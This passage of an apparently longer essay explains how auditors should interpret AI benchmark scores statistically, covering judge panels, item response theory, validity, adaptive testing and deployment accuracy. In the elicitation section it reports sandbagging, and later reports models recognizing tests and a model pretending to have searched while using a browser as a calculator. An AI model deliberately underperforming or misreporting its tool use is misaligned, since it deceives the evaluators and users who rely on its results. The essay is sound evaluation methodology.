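| These items, with this grader and prompt | Fixed | Fixed | Fixed | 1.1 |
| These items and this grader, with any sensible prompt | Fixed | Fixed | Random | 2.3 |
| Items like these, with this grader and prompt | Random | Fixed | Fixed | 2.1 |
| Items like these, with this prompt and any suitable grader | Random | Random | Fixed | 2.6 |
| Items like these, with any suitable grader and sensible prompt | Random | Random | Random | 3.3 |

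For the claim in the last row, unlimited items would reduce the standard error only to 2.5 points, because the test would still use one grader and one prompt. Keeping the original 200 items but using five prompts and three graders would reduce it to about 2.2 points.

An auditor can't calculate the last row from an ordinary log. If the testers used only one prompt, the log doesn't show how much the score varies between prompts, just as a single run doesn't show how much it varies between runs. The 2 points would have to come from another study or new tests. When a claim treats a facet as random but the test includes only one version of it, the correct interval is wider than the usual one by an unknown amount.

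*Uneven Evolution of Cognition Across Generations of Generative AI Models* (2026) compares six Gemini models on 428 items in nine subtests. Its statistical model treats the items and subtests as random and the Gemini models as fixed. The 428 items give a good idea of how much difficulty varies between items, but nine subtests are a small sample for a claim about cognitive tests in general.

### More questions can't replace more judges

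When an AI model grades the answers, the choice of judge can limit what a benchmark can show. In *Ask Which, Not How Good*, Anand (2026) applied generalizability theory to 350,000 judgments. Nine AI judges used a 0-to-5 scale to score answers from 42 systems (14 models with three prompts each) to questions from MT-Bench, Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2. A fourth set contained questions Anand had selected because they separated systems well.

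Anand measured *reliability*, the share of the variation in systems' measured scores that reflects real differences between them. Some of the remaining variation occurs because a judge likes a particular system more than other judges do, perhaps because it writes long answers. Every new question gives the judge another chance to reward the same habit, so adding questions never averages the preference away. With one judge and unlimited questions, the reliability approaches:

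system variance / (system variance + system-by-judge variance)

Only more judges or a better way of judging can raise this ceiling. The table compares the ceiling for a panel of all nine judges, including a deliberately weak one and an outdated one, with that for a panel of only the six current models. It also shows how many judges are needed to reach a reliability of 0.8, a common target, with 30 questions and three repeats.

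| Questions from | Ceiling, six current judges | Judges needed | Ceiling, all nine judges | Judges needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 0.80 | 5 | 0.60 | 25 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 0.83 | 3 | 0.71 | 7 |
| Arena-Hard | 0.92 | 1 | 0.79 | 2 |
| Anand's selected set | 0.93 | 1 | 0.75 | 2 |

The ceiling exists for any set of judges, but its height depends on which judges are included. For MT-Bench with the six current judges, it is 0.798, so a single judge cannot reach the 0.8 target with any number of questions. On the other three sets, a single current judge can reach 0.8 with enough questions. Anand concludes that a reliability figure is undefined until someone states which judges it covers.

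Changing the judges' instructions can reduce the need for more judges. When Anand used MT-Bench's own template, 1-to-10 scale and reference answers, the number of judges needed fell from 18 to 3 on matched data. Asking which of two answers is better, instead of for a score, nearly removed the problem and raised the ceiling to 0.986, although this test included only 11 systems.

Pairwise comparisons have a different problem, because the order of the answers can affect the result. A system won 8.6 percentage points more often when the judge saw its answer first. Suppose a contract requires a model to beat a named older model in 60% of comparisons. A model that wins 57% on average across both orders could pass with about 61% if its answers always come first and fail with about 53% if they always come second, so the contract should require each pair to be judged in both orders.

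Anand's figures are about telling systems apart, which is less demanding than deciding whether a system meets a threshold. If one judge is half a point stricter than another with every system, both will rank the systems in the same order. But if the pass mark is 4 out of 5, a system that gets 4.2 from the lenient judge will get 3.7 from the strict one and fail. Because a judge's general strictness cancels out in a comparison but adds to the error in a threshold decision, the numbers of judges in the table may be too low for an auditor who wants to know whether a typical judge would give a system at least 4.

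The parties can avoid this uncertainty by naming one judge, including its exact version and instructions, and agreeing that its score decides. The judge is then a fixed facet, so it doesn't matter whether other judges would agree. If they want the score to represent the opinion of competent judges in general, they should specify how to choose the panel and have several judges mark every answer.

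## When the score stands for an underlying capability

Accuracy on a pool of questions depends on the pool as well as on the AI model. A model that gets 90% of one medical board's questions right may get only 78% right from a board that asks harder ones. A regulator who asks whether a model can reason about medicine is usually asking about a latent capability, and wants an answer that doesn't depend on which board wrote the test.

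An auditor who reports on a latent capability needs two things that the earlier targets didn't require. The first is a *measurement model*, a formula that links the capability to the chance of a right answer. The second is evidence that the items measure this capability and not something else.

### From right answers to ability

The formulas come from *item response theory*, which psychologists developed for educational tests. The simplest is the Rasch formula:

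ln(p / (1 − p)) = θ − b

Here p is the chance that a model gets an item right, θ is the model's ability and b is the item's difficulty. The left side is the logarithm of the odds, measured in *logits*, so a 90% chance, or odds of 9 to 1, becomes ln(9) ≈ 2.20 logits. When ability equals difficulty, p is 50%.

Suppose the 200 items in the example are equally difficult. With 181 right and 19 wrong, the model's estimated ability is ln(181/19) ≈ 2.25 logits above the items' difficulty. For the standard error, *Confident Rankings with Fewer Items* (2026) gives the usual rule, which is to add up the *information* from each item and take one over the square root of the total. Under the Rasch formula, an item's information is p(1 − p), so the standard error is:

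1 / √(200 × 0.905 × 0.095) ≈ 0.24

The 95% range runs from about 1.78 to 2.73 logits, and the 90% threshold, at 2.20, is well inside it. Converted back to percentages, the range is 85.6% to 93.9%, almost the same as the Wilson interval. The formula doesn't make the verdict any clearer, but the auditor can use it to predict scores on easier or harder items.

| Difficulty of the 200 items | Expected score of this model | Score equivalent to the 90% line | Standard error of ability |
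|---|---|---|---|
| One logit easier | 96.3% | 96.1% | 0.37 |
| As in the example | 90.5% | 90.0% | 0.24 |
| One logit harder | 77.8% | 76.8% | 0.17 |
| Equal to the model's ability | 50% | 49% | 0.14 |

If the publisher replaced the items with ones a logit harder, a contract that still required 90% would demand much more ability than before. The equivalent pass mark would be about 77%.

Under the Rasch formula, the ability estimate depends only on the number of right answers, so two models with 181 right on the same items always get the same estimate. A common extension, the two-parameter formula, multiplies θ − b by the item's *discrimination*, which measures how sharply the item separates stronger models from weaker ones. The ability estimate then depends on which items a model got right. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) gives an example of two models that both score 83.3%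 but differ in estimated ability, because one did better on items that were harder and discriminated more.

Weighting items by their discrimination can reverse a verdict. In this formula, a model's estimated ability rises with the total discrimination of the items it got right. Suppose 20 of the 200 items have a discrimination of 2 and the rest have 1. A model that got 181 items right but missed 15 of the high-discrimination items has a total of 186. A model that got 179 right and missed only items with a discrimination of 1 has a total of 199, so its estimated ability is higher despite its lower score.

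The parties to a contract could fix the item difficulties, item discriminations and software in advance, and make payment depend on the resulting ability estimate. That rule would be deterministic, although the estimate would still be an uncertain measure of ability.

### How the assumptions fail for language models

The Rasch formula assumes that a single ability explains success on all the items. This assumption can fail even on a test of one subject. *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (2026) found evidence of two distinct abilities in results from one planning benchmark. *Measuring Competency, Not Performance* (Luo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested 71 models on 1,100 medical exam questions in 11 topics and removed the questions that didn't fit with the others in their topic, which left 645. Removing questions makes the formula fit better, but the estimate then describes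 a narrower ability than the original questions covered.

The formula also assumes that, once ability is taken into account, success on one item doesn't help predict success on another. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) points out that this assumption often fails when items are paraphrases, depend on the same passage or reward the same trick. The problem remains even if the model has no memory of earlier questions, because a trick that works on one item will also work on a near-duplicate.

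Repeated attempts at one item are an extreme case. If an auditor ran a perfectly repeatable model ten times and treated all 2,000 answers as independent, the standard error would fall from 0.24 to 0.08, even though the last nine runs added no information.

Another assumption is that an item has the same difficulty for every model. A hard item may be easy for a model that saw it in training. Luo and colleagues found models whose results didn't follow the usual order of difficulty. One of them, codex-mini, got 98.1% of the easy questions right but only 88.5% of the extremely easy ones. The cause is unknown, but a single ability estimate describes such a model poorly.

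The simplest formula also leaves out guessing. On a test with four options per question, a model that answers at random would score about 25%. If the 200 items had four options each and the auditor allowed for guessing, the estimated ability would fall from 2.25 to 1.93 logits, and the 90% line from 2.20 to 1.87.

Ignoring guessing can also create patterns that aren't there. Paquin and Jain (2026), in *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?*, found that stronger models' scores seemed to drop much more than weaker models' when a question needed more reasoning steps, with a correlation of −0.77. They then simulated models with no such weakness, and the same analysis gave −0.90. Weak models already scored close to what guessing would give, so their scores could not drop much further. When Paquin and Jain included guessing in the formula, a small but real effect remained.

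Finally, the estimated item difficulties depend on which models took the test. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) explains that a high failure rate may mean that an item is hard or that weak models attempted it. Educational testers can calibrate items on large samples of students, but AI evaluators often have only tens or hundreds of distinct models. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) says this can make the difficulty estimates much less precise. Many of those models are also closely related. Paquin and Jain's 1,000 models covered only 50 combinations of model family and size.

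The standard error of 0.24 is calculated as if the difficulties were known. If they were all wrong by 0.1 logits in the same direction, the estimated ability would also be wrong by 0.1 logits, which is more than the distance between this model and the 90% line.

### Precise measurements of the wrong thing

A test has *validity* for a purpose if its results reflect what the tester wants to measure. It has *precision* if the results would vary little if the tester measured again. Adding benchmark items can make an ability estimate more precise without making the test more valid. For example, a mathematics test with very long questions might partly measure reading, and 10,000 such questions would measure the same mixture of mathematics and reading very precisely.

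Validity therefore needs evidence from outside the score. Results on a mathematics benchmark should correlate more strongly with other tests of mathematics than with tests of unrelated abilities. They should also predict success at mathematical work that wasn't on the test.

Test results can agree because of model size rather than a shared ability. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) analysed results on 19 reasoning tasks. A standard method found one dominant factor, which explained 72% of the variation the tasks had in common. This factor also tracked the number of parameters in the models, so it may not be purely "general reasoning". Bigger models tend to do better on almost everything, so the tests would agree to some extent even if they measured quite different abilities.

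Kearns proposed a method that includes model size explicitly. It predicted results more accurately on 12 of the 19 left-out tasks, but the average improvement wasn't statistically significant. This is more a reason to be careful about the names researchers give statistical factors than proof that the new factors are real capabilities.

MMLU shows that precise estimates do not guarantee validity. Paquin and Jain estimated the difficulty of its 14,042 questions twice, using separate groups of 500 models, and the two sets of estimates had a correlation of 0.99. Related models appearing in both groups probably raised the correlation. Yet the questions did not measure exactly one ability. Ability in science and mathematics subjects had a correlation of 0.965 with ability in the other subjects, and treating them as two abilities predicted held-out answers better than treating them as one.

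Paquin and Jain conclude that MMLU mainly measures how well models retrieve facts, but the evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that there are two abilities. The text features they used to represent reasoning and retrieval explained less than 4% of the variation in difficulty. They also found that 22% of the 50 best models overall were not among the 50 best in science and mathematics, but equally large random groups of subjects gave almost the same figure.

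For most models, a correlation of 0.965 is high enough that the overall score is a good guide to both abilities. It is a worse guide for models tuned for reasoning, some of which were much stronger in science and mathematics than elsewhere. A developer trying to pass a threshold may well build an unusual model, so an auditor can't assume that a test valid for typical models is valid for this one.

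### The UK institute's method

Evaluators often want to combine several benchmarks into one estimate of a capability. *HiBayES* (2025), by Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute, presents a *hierarchical* Bayesian method for this, which treats questions as parts of benchmarks and benchmarks as parts of broader domains such as coding. It pulls the estimate for each part towards the average of its group, and further when there is less data. This makes small samples more useful, but it could also hide a real exception, such as a model's unusual skill at one dangerous task for which the evaluators have only a few results.

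In one demonstration, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 1,257 coding questions and 6,768 reasoning questions. Luettgau and colleagues estimated its success rate at 47% for coding (95% range 44% to 49%) and 84% for reasoning (95% range 83% to 85%). They warn that conventional error bars are too narrow, but they compare their 95% ranges with bars of only one standard error. The ordinary 95% formula gives nearly the same ranges as theirs for these two domains.

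The methods differ on the overall figure. Averaging all the answers gives about 78%, mostly because there were more reasoning questions. Weighting the two domains equally gives about 66%, and the hierarchical estimate also falls midway between the domains. A model could therefore pass or fail a 70% threshold for "overall capability" depending on the weights. Collecting more data wouldn't show which weights are right, because they are part of the definition of the capability.

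Luettgau and colleagues also tested four models on GAIA's 165 tasks, with about ten attempts per task at each setting and 11,650 in all. On most tasks, the attempts either all succeeded or all failed. A statistical model that gave each task its own chance of success fitted these results better than one that didn't. This is more evidence that repeated attempts aren't a substitute for more tasks.

According to their flowchart for choosing a method, evaluators don't need statistics if the system's output is deterministic. That is correct for accuracy on the benchmark but not for the underlying capability, because the choice of items could still have been lucky.

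### Adaptive testing

Easy items provide little information about a strong model's ability. In the example, each item has an information value of 0.086, compared with 0.25 for an item that the model has an even chance of getting right. About 69 such even-chance items would measure the model's ability as precisely as all 200 items in the example.

*Adaptive testing* uses this to save time. The procedure in *Leveraging Computerized Adaptive Testing for Cost-effective Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), which covers medical questions, works like this:

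1. The software picks a first item at random from a bank of items with known difficulties.
2. After each answer, it updates its estimate of the model's ability.
3. It picks the unused item that would be most informative at that ability.
4. It stops after a set number of items, or when the standard error is small enough.

Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, calibrated six benchmarks on results from 102 models and then tested six other models at many stages of their training. They checked validity by using a model's result on one benchmark to predict its rank on another that targets the same capability. With ten items per benchmark, their method's predictions were off by 10.1 places on average, compared with 20.0 for an earlier method with the same number of items. Compared with a different method that used 143 items, theirs reduced the error only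 from 8.7 to 8.6. These results come from models still in training, which vary in ability much more than the finished models an auditor would compare with a threshold.

Adaptive tests complicate audits. On a good adaptive test, weak and strong models both get about half the items right, so the percentage correct is meaningless without the item difficulties. Ling and colleagues note that different models also get different sequences of items, which makes results harder to compare and reproduce. The auditor therefore needs the item bank and the selection software as well as the answers.

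The method also requires a calibrated item bank. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) cites a reduction of up to 90% in the number of items, but warns that such banks may not exist for new benchmarks or for safety-critical tasks that need full coverage. Even with a perfect bank, close decisions require many items. The testers would need about 4,700 ideally matched items to separate an ability of 2.25 from a line at 2.20, compared with about 14,000 like those in the example.

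### Does ability predict better than accuracy?

If an ability estimate captures something more lasting than a score, it should predict answers to unseen questions better than the score does. *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-based Evaluation* (2025) found that it did on every dataset tested. Average scores changed with the difficulty of the questions in each subset, while ability estimates carried over better from one subset to another.

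Other results are harder to interpret, often because the comparison was too easy:

| Study | Test | Result | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues | Held-out models' answers to held-out medical questions | 83.3% predicted correctly | None for plain accuracy |
| Luo and colleagues | Agreement with rankings on six outside benchmarks | Average correlation of 0.564 | 0.541 for plain accuracy |
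| Zhang, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Scores* | 41 models' answers to unseen maths questions, using 35 separate abilities | AUC of 0.80 to 0.89 | 0.50 for plain accuracy |
| *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) | Refusals by a model family left out of the calibration | AUC of 0.834 | 0.863 for a simple lookup |

The AUC is the probability that a method ranks a random positive case, such as a right answer, above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.50. In Zhang and colleagues' study, plain accuracy could do no better than guessing because it gave the same prediction for every unseen question. The result shows that information about individual questions is useful, but a fairer baseline would also have used some of that information.

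The refusal study did include such a rival, which predicted whether a model would refuse a prompt from how often other models had refused the same prompt in the same language. In one test, this worked better than the item response method, which estimates an ability. The item response method did better in the other two tests, where it was given some results from every model family beforehand.

When Luo and colleagues compared ability and plain accuracy against six outside benchmarks, ability did better on four and tied on two, but none of the individual differences was statistically significant. The correlations imply that ranking models by ability matches the outside benchmarks' order for roughly 78% of model pairs, compared with roughly 77% for plain accuracy.

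Ability estimates have a clear advantage over accuracy when the old and new tests differ in difficulty. There is much less reason to expect them to help when both tests are random draws from one pool, so an auditor can then use accuracy and avoid the extra assumptions that ability estimates require.

### Having a capability and lacking it

Some thresholds are meant to show that a model has a useful ability, and others that it lacks a dangerous one. The second claim is much harder to support. Solving a difficult problem shows that a model can solve it, provided the model had no help, could not have seen the problem before and could not have guessed the answer. But a model may fail because it lacks the ability or because the testers used a poor prompt, gave it too little time or left out a tool it needed.

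Getting a model to perform at its best, which testers call *elicitation*, can make a large difference to its score. In the GAIA tests, allowing o3-mini more reasoning raised its success rate at every level of difficulty. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) notes that scores can also be misleadingly low because a model refuses to answer or deliberately does worse than it can, which researchers call *sandbagging*.

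Suppose a company treats a model as safe if its ability corresponds to less than 50% on a 200-item test of dangerous knowledge. The model refuses to answer 50 of the questions and gets 80 of the other 150 right. Its score is 40%, with a 95% Wilson interval of 33.5% to 46.9%, which is entirely below 50%. But it got 53% of the questions it answered right, so if it knows the refused material equally well, its ability is above the threshold.

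The interval is valid for how this configuration would score on more items of the same kind, but not for the model's underlying capability. Adding items or runs would not help, because the model would keep refusing. Refusals are visible in the log, so the auditor can work out that the model would have scored between 40% and 65% if it had answered everything. Sandbagging looks like ordinary wrong answers, so the auditor cannot work out a similar range from the log.

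Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, describe the problem mathematically. They put dangers on a scale of severity and take the highest level at which a model passes a test as the estimate of how dangerous it is. If models never pass tests above their true level, this estimate can be too low but never too high. The chance that it falls below a threshold y*, when the model's true level is y, is:

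exp(−∫ r(u) du), with the integral running from y* to y

Here r is the sensitivity of the tests at each level. If the model is one unit above the threshold and the sensitivity is 1 throughout that range, the tests miss the crossing 37% of the time (e⁻¹). With a sensitivity of 3, they miss it 5% of the time. If none of the tests cover that range, they always miss it.

The formula shows where new tests would help most, but evaluators rarely know r. To estimate it, they would need models known to have the dangerous ability, so they could count how often the tests detect it. The assumption that models never pass tests above their level can also fail, for instance if a model has memorized the answers. An auditor can deal with memorization by writing new questions, but there is no equally simple way to deal with hidden ability.

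### What the auditor needs

An auditor assessing a claim that a model lacks a capability should first ask whose efforts the claim covers. Testers can check whether a skilled team with two weeks, a stated budget and the ability to retrain the model could get it to do the task, but they can't check that nobody could. The Forum similarly recommends matching the effort to what a realistic adversary could achieve, and testing versions of the model with fewer safety restrictions, because attackers may be able to remove them. The auditor needs a record of the prompts, tools and training methods the team tried, and of whether the scores were still rising when the team stopped.

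The auditor also needs several indicators, preferably with different weaknesses. If three tests each had an independent 20% chance of missing a capability, all three would miss it less than 1% of the time. If all three used the same badly prompted model, the chance of all three missing it could still be close to 20%. A multiple-choice test, a practical task and a trial in which novices work with the model are less likely to all fail for the same reason.

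Evaluators also have to decide what level on each test should cause concern. *Deriving Capability Levels From Evaluation Results*, a guide by the AI security company Irregular, suggests plotting success rates against difficulty and finding where the curve crosses a chosen rate, such as 10%. Under the Rasch formula, the difficulty at which a model succeeds 10% of the time is 4.4 logits higher than the difficulty at which it succeeds 90% of the time, so two evaluators who choose different rates could report very different levels from the same data. A low rate makes sense when the concern is attackers who can keep trying until something works, while the buyer of a medical system would want a high rate.

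Finally, the auditor needs a margin between the measured score and the level of concern, with evidence for its size. METR's template sets its thresholds low to provide this margin. Suppose the level of concern is 50% on a test of equally difficult items, and that in earlier, similar models, extra elicitation raised ability by at most 0.9 logits. A model that would reach 50% after such a gain scores about 29% before it. The testers should therefore look more closely at any model that gets more than 57 of 200 items right in the initial test, and should also allow for sampling error.

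This margin is only as reliable as the comparison with earlier models. A new model might benefit much more from tools or retraining than they did, and people often find better ways to use a model after its release. The Frontier Model Forum suggests leaving room for these improvements or treating the results as valid for a limited time. A finding that a model lacks a capability should therefore include a deadline for retesting.

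## When the score stands for performance in deployment

A hospital group that buys software to summarize patient records wants to know what share of next year's summaries its doctors will be able to use, and may care little about how well the software understands medicine. If its contract requires 90% of those summaries to be usable, the requirement is about performance in deployment.

Before the software goes live, an auditor can only estimate its performance in deployment, because nobody can list next year's records in advance. A margin of error for other questions like the benchmark's isn't enough for this estimate, because the real work may differ from those questions.

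### What the percentage is a percentage of

"90% accurate in use" has no definite value until the parties settle six things:

| Part | What the parties have to decide | Example |
|---|---|---|
| System | Which version, inside what other software? | Version 4.1, opened from the hospitals' records system |
| Users | Who works with it, and with what training? | Ward doctors after an hour's training |
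| Tasks | Which work, in what mix? | Every discharge summary the doctors request |
| Period | From when until when? | 1 January to 31 December |
| Outcome | What counts as success? | A second doctor finds no error that could affect treatment |
| Weights | How much does each failure count? | Every summary counts equally |

The weights given to different mistakes can reverse a decision. Suppose product X makes 50 mistakes in 1,000 summaries, ten of them dangerous, and product Y makes 80, one of them dangerous. X is more accurate, at 95% against 92%. But if a dangerous mistake counts as much as 50 ordinary ones, X's weighted total is 540 and Y's is 129.

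### The same model in other hands

Several recent studies changed one of these parts and kept the others roughly the same, which gives an idea of how much each part can matter.

The system that evaluators test may differ from the one people use. Evaluators usually test a model through its API (application programming interface), which lets other programs send it requests, while most people type into a chat window. Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, sent identical prompts both ways to seven ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini systems, using items from nine benchmarks and five trials of each. Accuracy was 3.4 percentage points higher through the API on average. The largest gap, 28.4 points, was for Claude Haiku 4.5 on a test of whether a model sides with whoever is telling the story. Scores were sometimes higher in the chat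 window. GPT 5.3 Instant, for example, scored 93.9% there on a test of social bias and 91.5% through the API.

The researchers couldn't confirm that the companies run exactly the same model behind both channels, so part of the gap may come from different models. The buyer of a chat product has the same problem either way. But if the hospitals' software sends its requests through the API, the API score is the relevant one.

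A model's score also depends on the agent program that runs it. On *AlphaEval* (2026), a set of 94 tasks taken from companies' real requirements, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 64.41 out of 100 in Claude Code and 53.45 in Codex.

Changing the users had a much larger effect in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, a randomized study by Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026). They gave 1,298 people in the UK descriptions of medical problems and asked what might be wrong and what to do about it. Three models working alone named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%, worse than a control group who mostly searched the internet or relied on what they knew.

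The transcripts show where accuracy was lost. The models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of conversations, partly because people left out symptoms, and people then often failed to pick the right suggestion. Scores on exam questions about the same conditions didn't predict these failures. In several cases a model scored above 80% on the exam questions while its users scored below 20%. Replacing the people with simulated patients didn't help much, because the simulated patients did better than the participants and the two sets of results were only weakly correlated. The participants were imagining an illness, and the models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+) are now old, so the gap may be a different size today. I would still not accept an exam score as evidence about a product that the public will talk to.

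The outcome is the only other part with good evidence. SWE-bench Verified counts a software repair as successful if it passes automated tests, but a project's maintainers use their own standards to decide whether to accept it. For METR's *Many SWE-bench Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written repairs without knowing whether a person or an AI had written them. Their acceptance rate was about 24 percentage points below the benchmark score.

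That figure is adjusted because the maintainers accepted only 68% of the human repairs that their projects had adopted. The researchers divided acceptance rates by 68%, and without this adjustment the gap is 35 points. The adjusted gap is relevant to a buyer who wants AI repairs to be as acceptable as human ones, and the 35-point gap to a buyer who wants to know how many a maintainer would accept. The agents also had no chance to respond to comments, which a human developer would normally have.

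Results in use aren't always worse than results on a fixed benchmark. In a small pilot called ARIA, NIST (2025) rated three applications for risk, from 0 to 10, both on a few fixed prompts and in trials with ordinary people. A travel planner's risk score rose from 0.72 on the fixed prompts to 2.36 with people, but a meal planner's fell from 6.30 to 2.80. One of the meal planner's eight prompts was an unusual request for hamburgers and hot dogs, "the more raw, the better".

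*Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (2026) collects 28 cases from education, healthcare and software engineering and finds that systems with strong benchmark results often were not reliably useful. The cases can show that this happens but not how often, because researchers may pay more attention to disappointing products.

### Why more items don't help

Suppose the hospital software would get 90.5% on an endless supply of benchmark questions but only 87.5% in use. The three-point difference is a *bias* that pushes every benchmark result upward. Adding items reduces sampling error but not this bias, so the interval narrows around 90.5% instead of 87.5%.

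| Result | 95% interval | Includes the 87.5% in use? | Includes the 90% threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 181 of 200 | 86.4% to 94.6% | Yes | Yes |
| 724 of 800 | 88.5% to 92.5% | No | Yes |
| 18,100 of 20,000 | 90.1% to 90.9% | No | No |

With 200 items, the auditor would correctly report that the result is too close to call, but with 20,000 the auditor would wrongly report with confidence that the software meets the requirement. Counting the answers on a benchmark can't settle a question about deployment, however large the benchmark is.

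### Reweighting the score

A gap like this can arise simply because the benchmark has the wrong mix of tasks. Suppose 100 of the 200 items are routine records, of which the software gets 98 right, and 100 are hard ones, of which it gets 83 right. The score is 90.5%. If 70% of the hospitals' real records are hard, the expected accuracy is:

0.3 × 98% + 0.7 × 83% = 87.5%

More generally, if a share h of the real records is hard, expected accuracy is 98% − 15h percentage points. It reaches 90% only if h is at most 8/15, or about 53%. A hospital group that knows what share of its records is hard can check this before spending money on more testing.

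The new estimate is less precise than the old one because half the items now get 70% of the weight. Its standard error is √(0.3² × 0.98 × 0.02/100 + 0.7² × 0.83 × 0.17/100), or 2.7 points, so the 95% range is about 82% to 93%, which still includes 90%. If the testers had known the mix beforehand, they could have reduced the standard error to 2.2 points by using about 28 routine records and 172 hard ones.

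Reweighting assumes that the software performs as well on each group of records in the hospitals as it did on the benchmark, so that it gets 83% of hard records right in both. It also assumes that somebody knows the hospitals' mix of records. When either assumption is doubtful, the auditor can report a range instead of a single figure. The table leaves out sampling error, which would widen every range.

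| What the auditor knows about the mix | What the auditor knows about performance | Accuracy in use |
|---|---|---|
| 70% hard | It carries over | 87.5% |
| 40% to 60% hard | It carries over | 89% to 92% |
| Nothing | It carries over | 83% to 98% |
| 70% hard | Within five points on each group | 82.5% to 91.6% |
| 50% to 80% hard | Within five points on each group | 81% to 94% |
| Nothing | Nothing | 0% to 100% |

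The five points need their own evidence, perhaps from earlier products that the same hospitals tested before and after installing them. Bean's study suggests that five points is far too optimistic for a chatbot that patients would use at home.

A wide range of possible accuracies can still be enough to decide whether the software passes. Suppose 10% of the real records are of a kind that the benchmark doesn't include, such as handwritten notes, and the rest are 70% hard. The software's accuracy would be 78.75% if it got every handwritten note wrong and 88.75% if it got every one right. Both are below the 90% threshold, so, apart from sampling error, the auditor can conclude that the software fails without knowing anything about handwritten notes.

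### Drawing the test from real use

Testers with access to real tasks can sample from them instead of guessing at the mix. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI took ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user message and had the new model write the next answer. An AI grader then looked for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deceiving the user about what tools the model had used. After the release, the researchers compared the predicted rates of misbehaviour with the real ones. The study covers about 1.3 million conversations from four releases.

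When a kind of misbehaviour became at least 1.5 times more or less common, the method predicted the direction correctly 84% of the time. One of OpenAI's usual test sets, which uses prompts that caused trouble before, covers only disallowed content, such as sexual material. In those categories, it predicted the direction correctly 54% of the time, compared with 92% for the new method. The new method's predicted rates were generally within a factor of two to five of the real ones. For GPT-5.4, however, assuming no change from the previous model did at least as well on average.

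The worst prediction concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had done a search. The researchers predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations and later found 35.2, about 21 times as many. Whether this error matters depends on the threshold. The model would meet a limit of 1 in 1,000 at either rate, but if the limit were 1 in 10,000, evaluators relying on the prediction would pass a model that should fail.

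The researchers also worked out which of the two assumptions had failed. They measured the effect of the test environment by rerunning GPT-5.4 on conversations from its own release and comparing the results with its actual behavior. They measured the effect of the task mix by comparing those reruns with reruns on the older conversations. The largest errors came mainly from the test environment. If the environment had matched real use perfectly, the worst remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

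Real conversations have another advantage, because a model that recognizes a test may behave differently in it. When the researchers asked a separate copy of GPT-5.2 to tell tests from real use, it labelled as tests at least 98.9% of the transcripts from each kind of conventional test, 5.4% of real conversations, and a similar share of the researchers' simulated conversations.

External auditors rarely have access to a company's private conversations. Predictions made with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. That is accurate enough to tell common problems from rare ones, but not to check whether a limit is met when the estimate is close to it.

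### Failures too rare to see

The hospital group's greatest worry may be a summary that leaves out a dangerous allergy. Suppose testers try 1,000 randomly chosen records and this never happens. If each trial has an independent chance p of failure, the chance of n clean trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that would make this chance only 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 20, which is 2.996. So 1,000 trials without a failure show only that the failure rate is below about 0.3%. Medical researchers call this the rule of three, and *Missing data as data* credits it to Hanley and Lippman-Hand.

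If the true rate were 1 in 2,000, a test of 1,000 records would come out clean 61% of the time. A hospital group that produces 100,000 summaries a year would then have about 50 with a missing allergy. Ruling out lower rates takes many more trials, especially if one of them fails:

| Rate to rule out at 95% confidence | Trials needed with no failures | Trials needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
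| 1 in 100 | 300 | 470 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,700 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 47,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3 million | 4.7 million |

The bound is an upper limit, not an estimate. The same software would get a bound of 3% after 100 clean trials and 0.3% after 1,000. When drug regulators use the rule to label side effects that turn up only after a drug goes on sale, the label can make an effect look more common than it is, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes.

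Finding no failures is also weak evidence if nobody looked carefully for them. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for people who review medical studies, recommends asking how thorough the search for harm was, how many patients the researchers studied and for how long. The same questions apply here. If the graders notice only half of the missing allergies, the bound doubles to 0.6%. If the 1,000 trials were ten runs on each of 100 records, and the software treats a record the same way every time, the bound is 3%.

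### What testing can't reach

Engineers met this limit long before language models. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, considered the requirement that critical aircraft systems fail less than once in a billion hours. They calculated what someone with no earlier beliefs about a program should conclude after t₀ hours without a failure. The chance that it will run for another t hours without one is:

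t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without failure, the chance of another 1,000 is therefore 50%, and the chance of another 10,000 is 9%. For a 50% chance of a billion hours without failure, the tester would first have to observe a billion. Other evidence, such as a good record with similar products, raises confidence somewhat, but they found that it is usually far from enough.

Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* describes the same problem in terms of testing time. If a system may fail only once in a billion ten-hour flights, testing one copy would take about 1.1 million years on average to produce a failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, it would take 114 years.

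They also describe an exception. The wait is so long because flight software handles ten or more inputs a second, but a system that handles one input a day, and that testers can try every tenth of a second, would need only 1.3 years of testing. Some AI systems are like this because they make few important decisions and testers can run thousands of cases in parallel.

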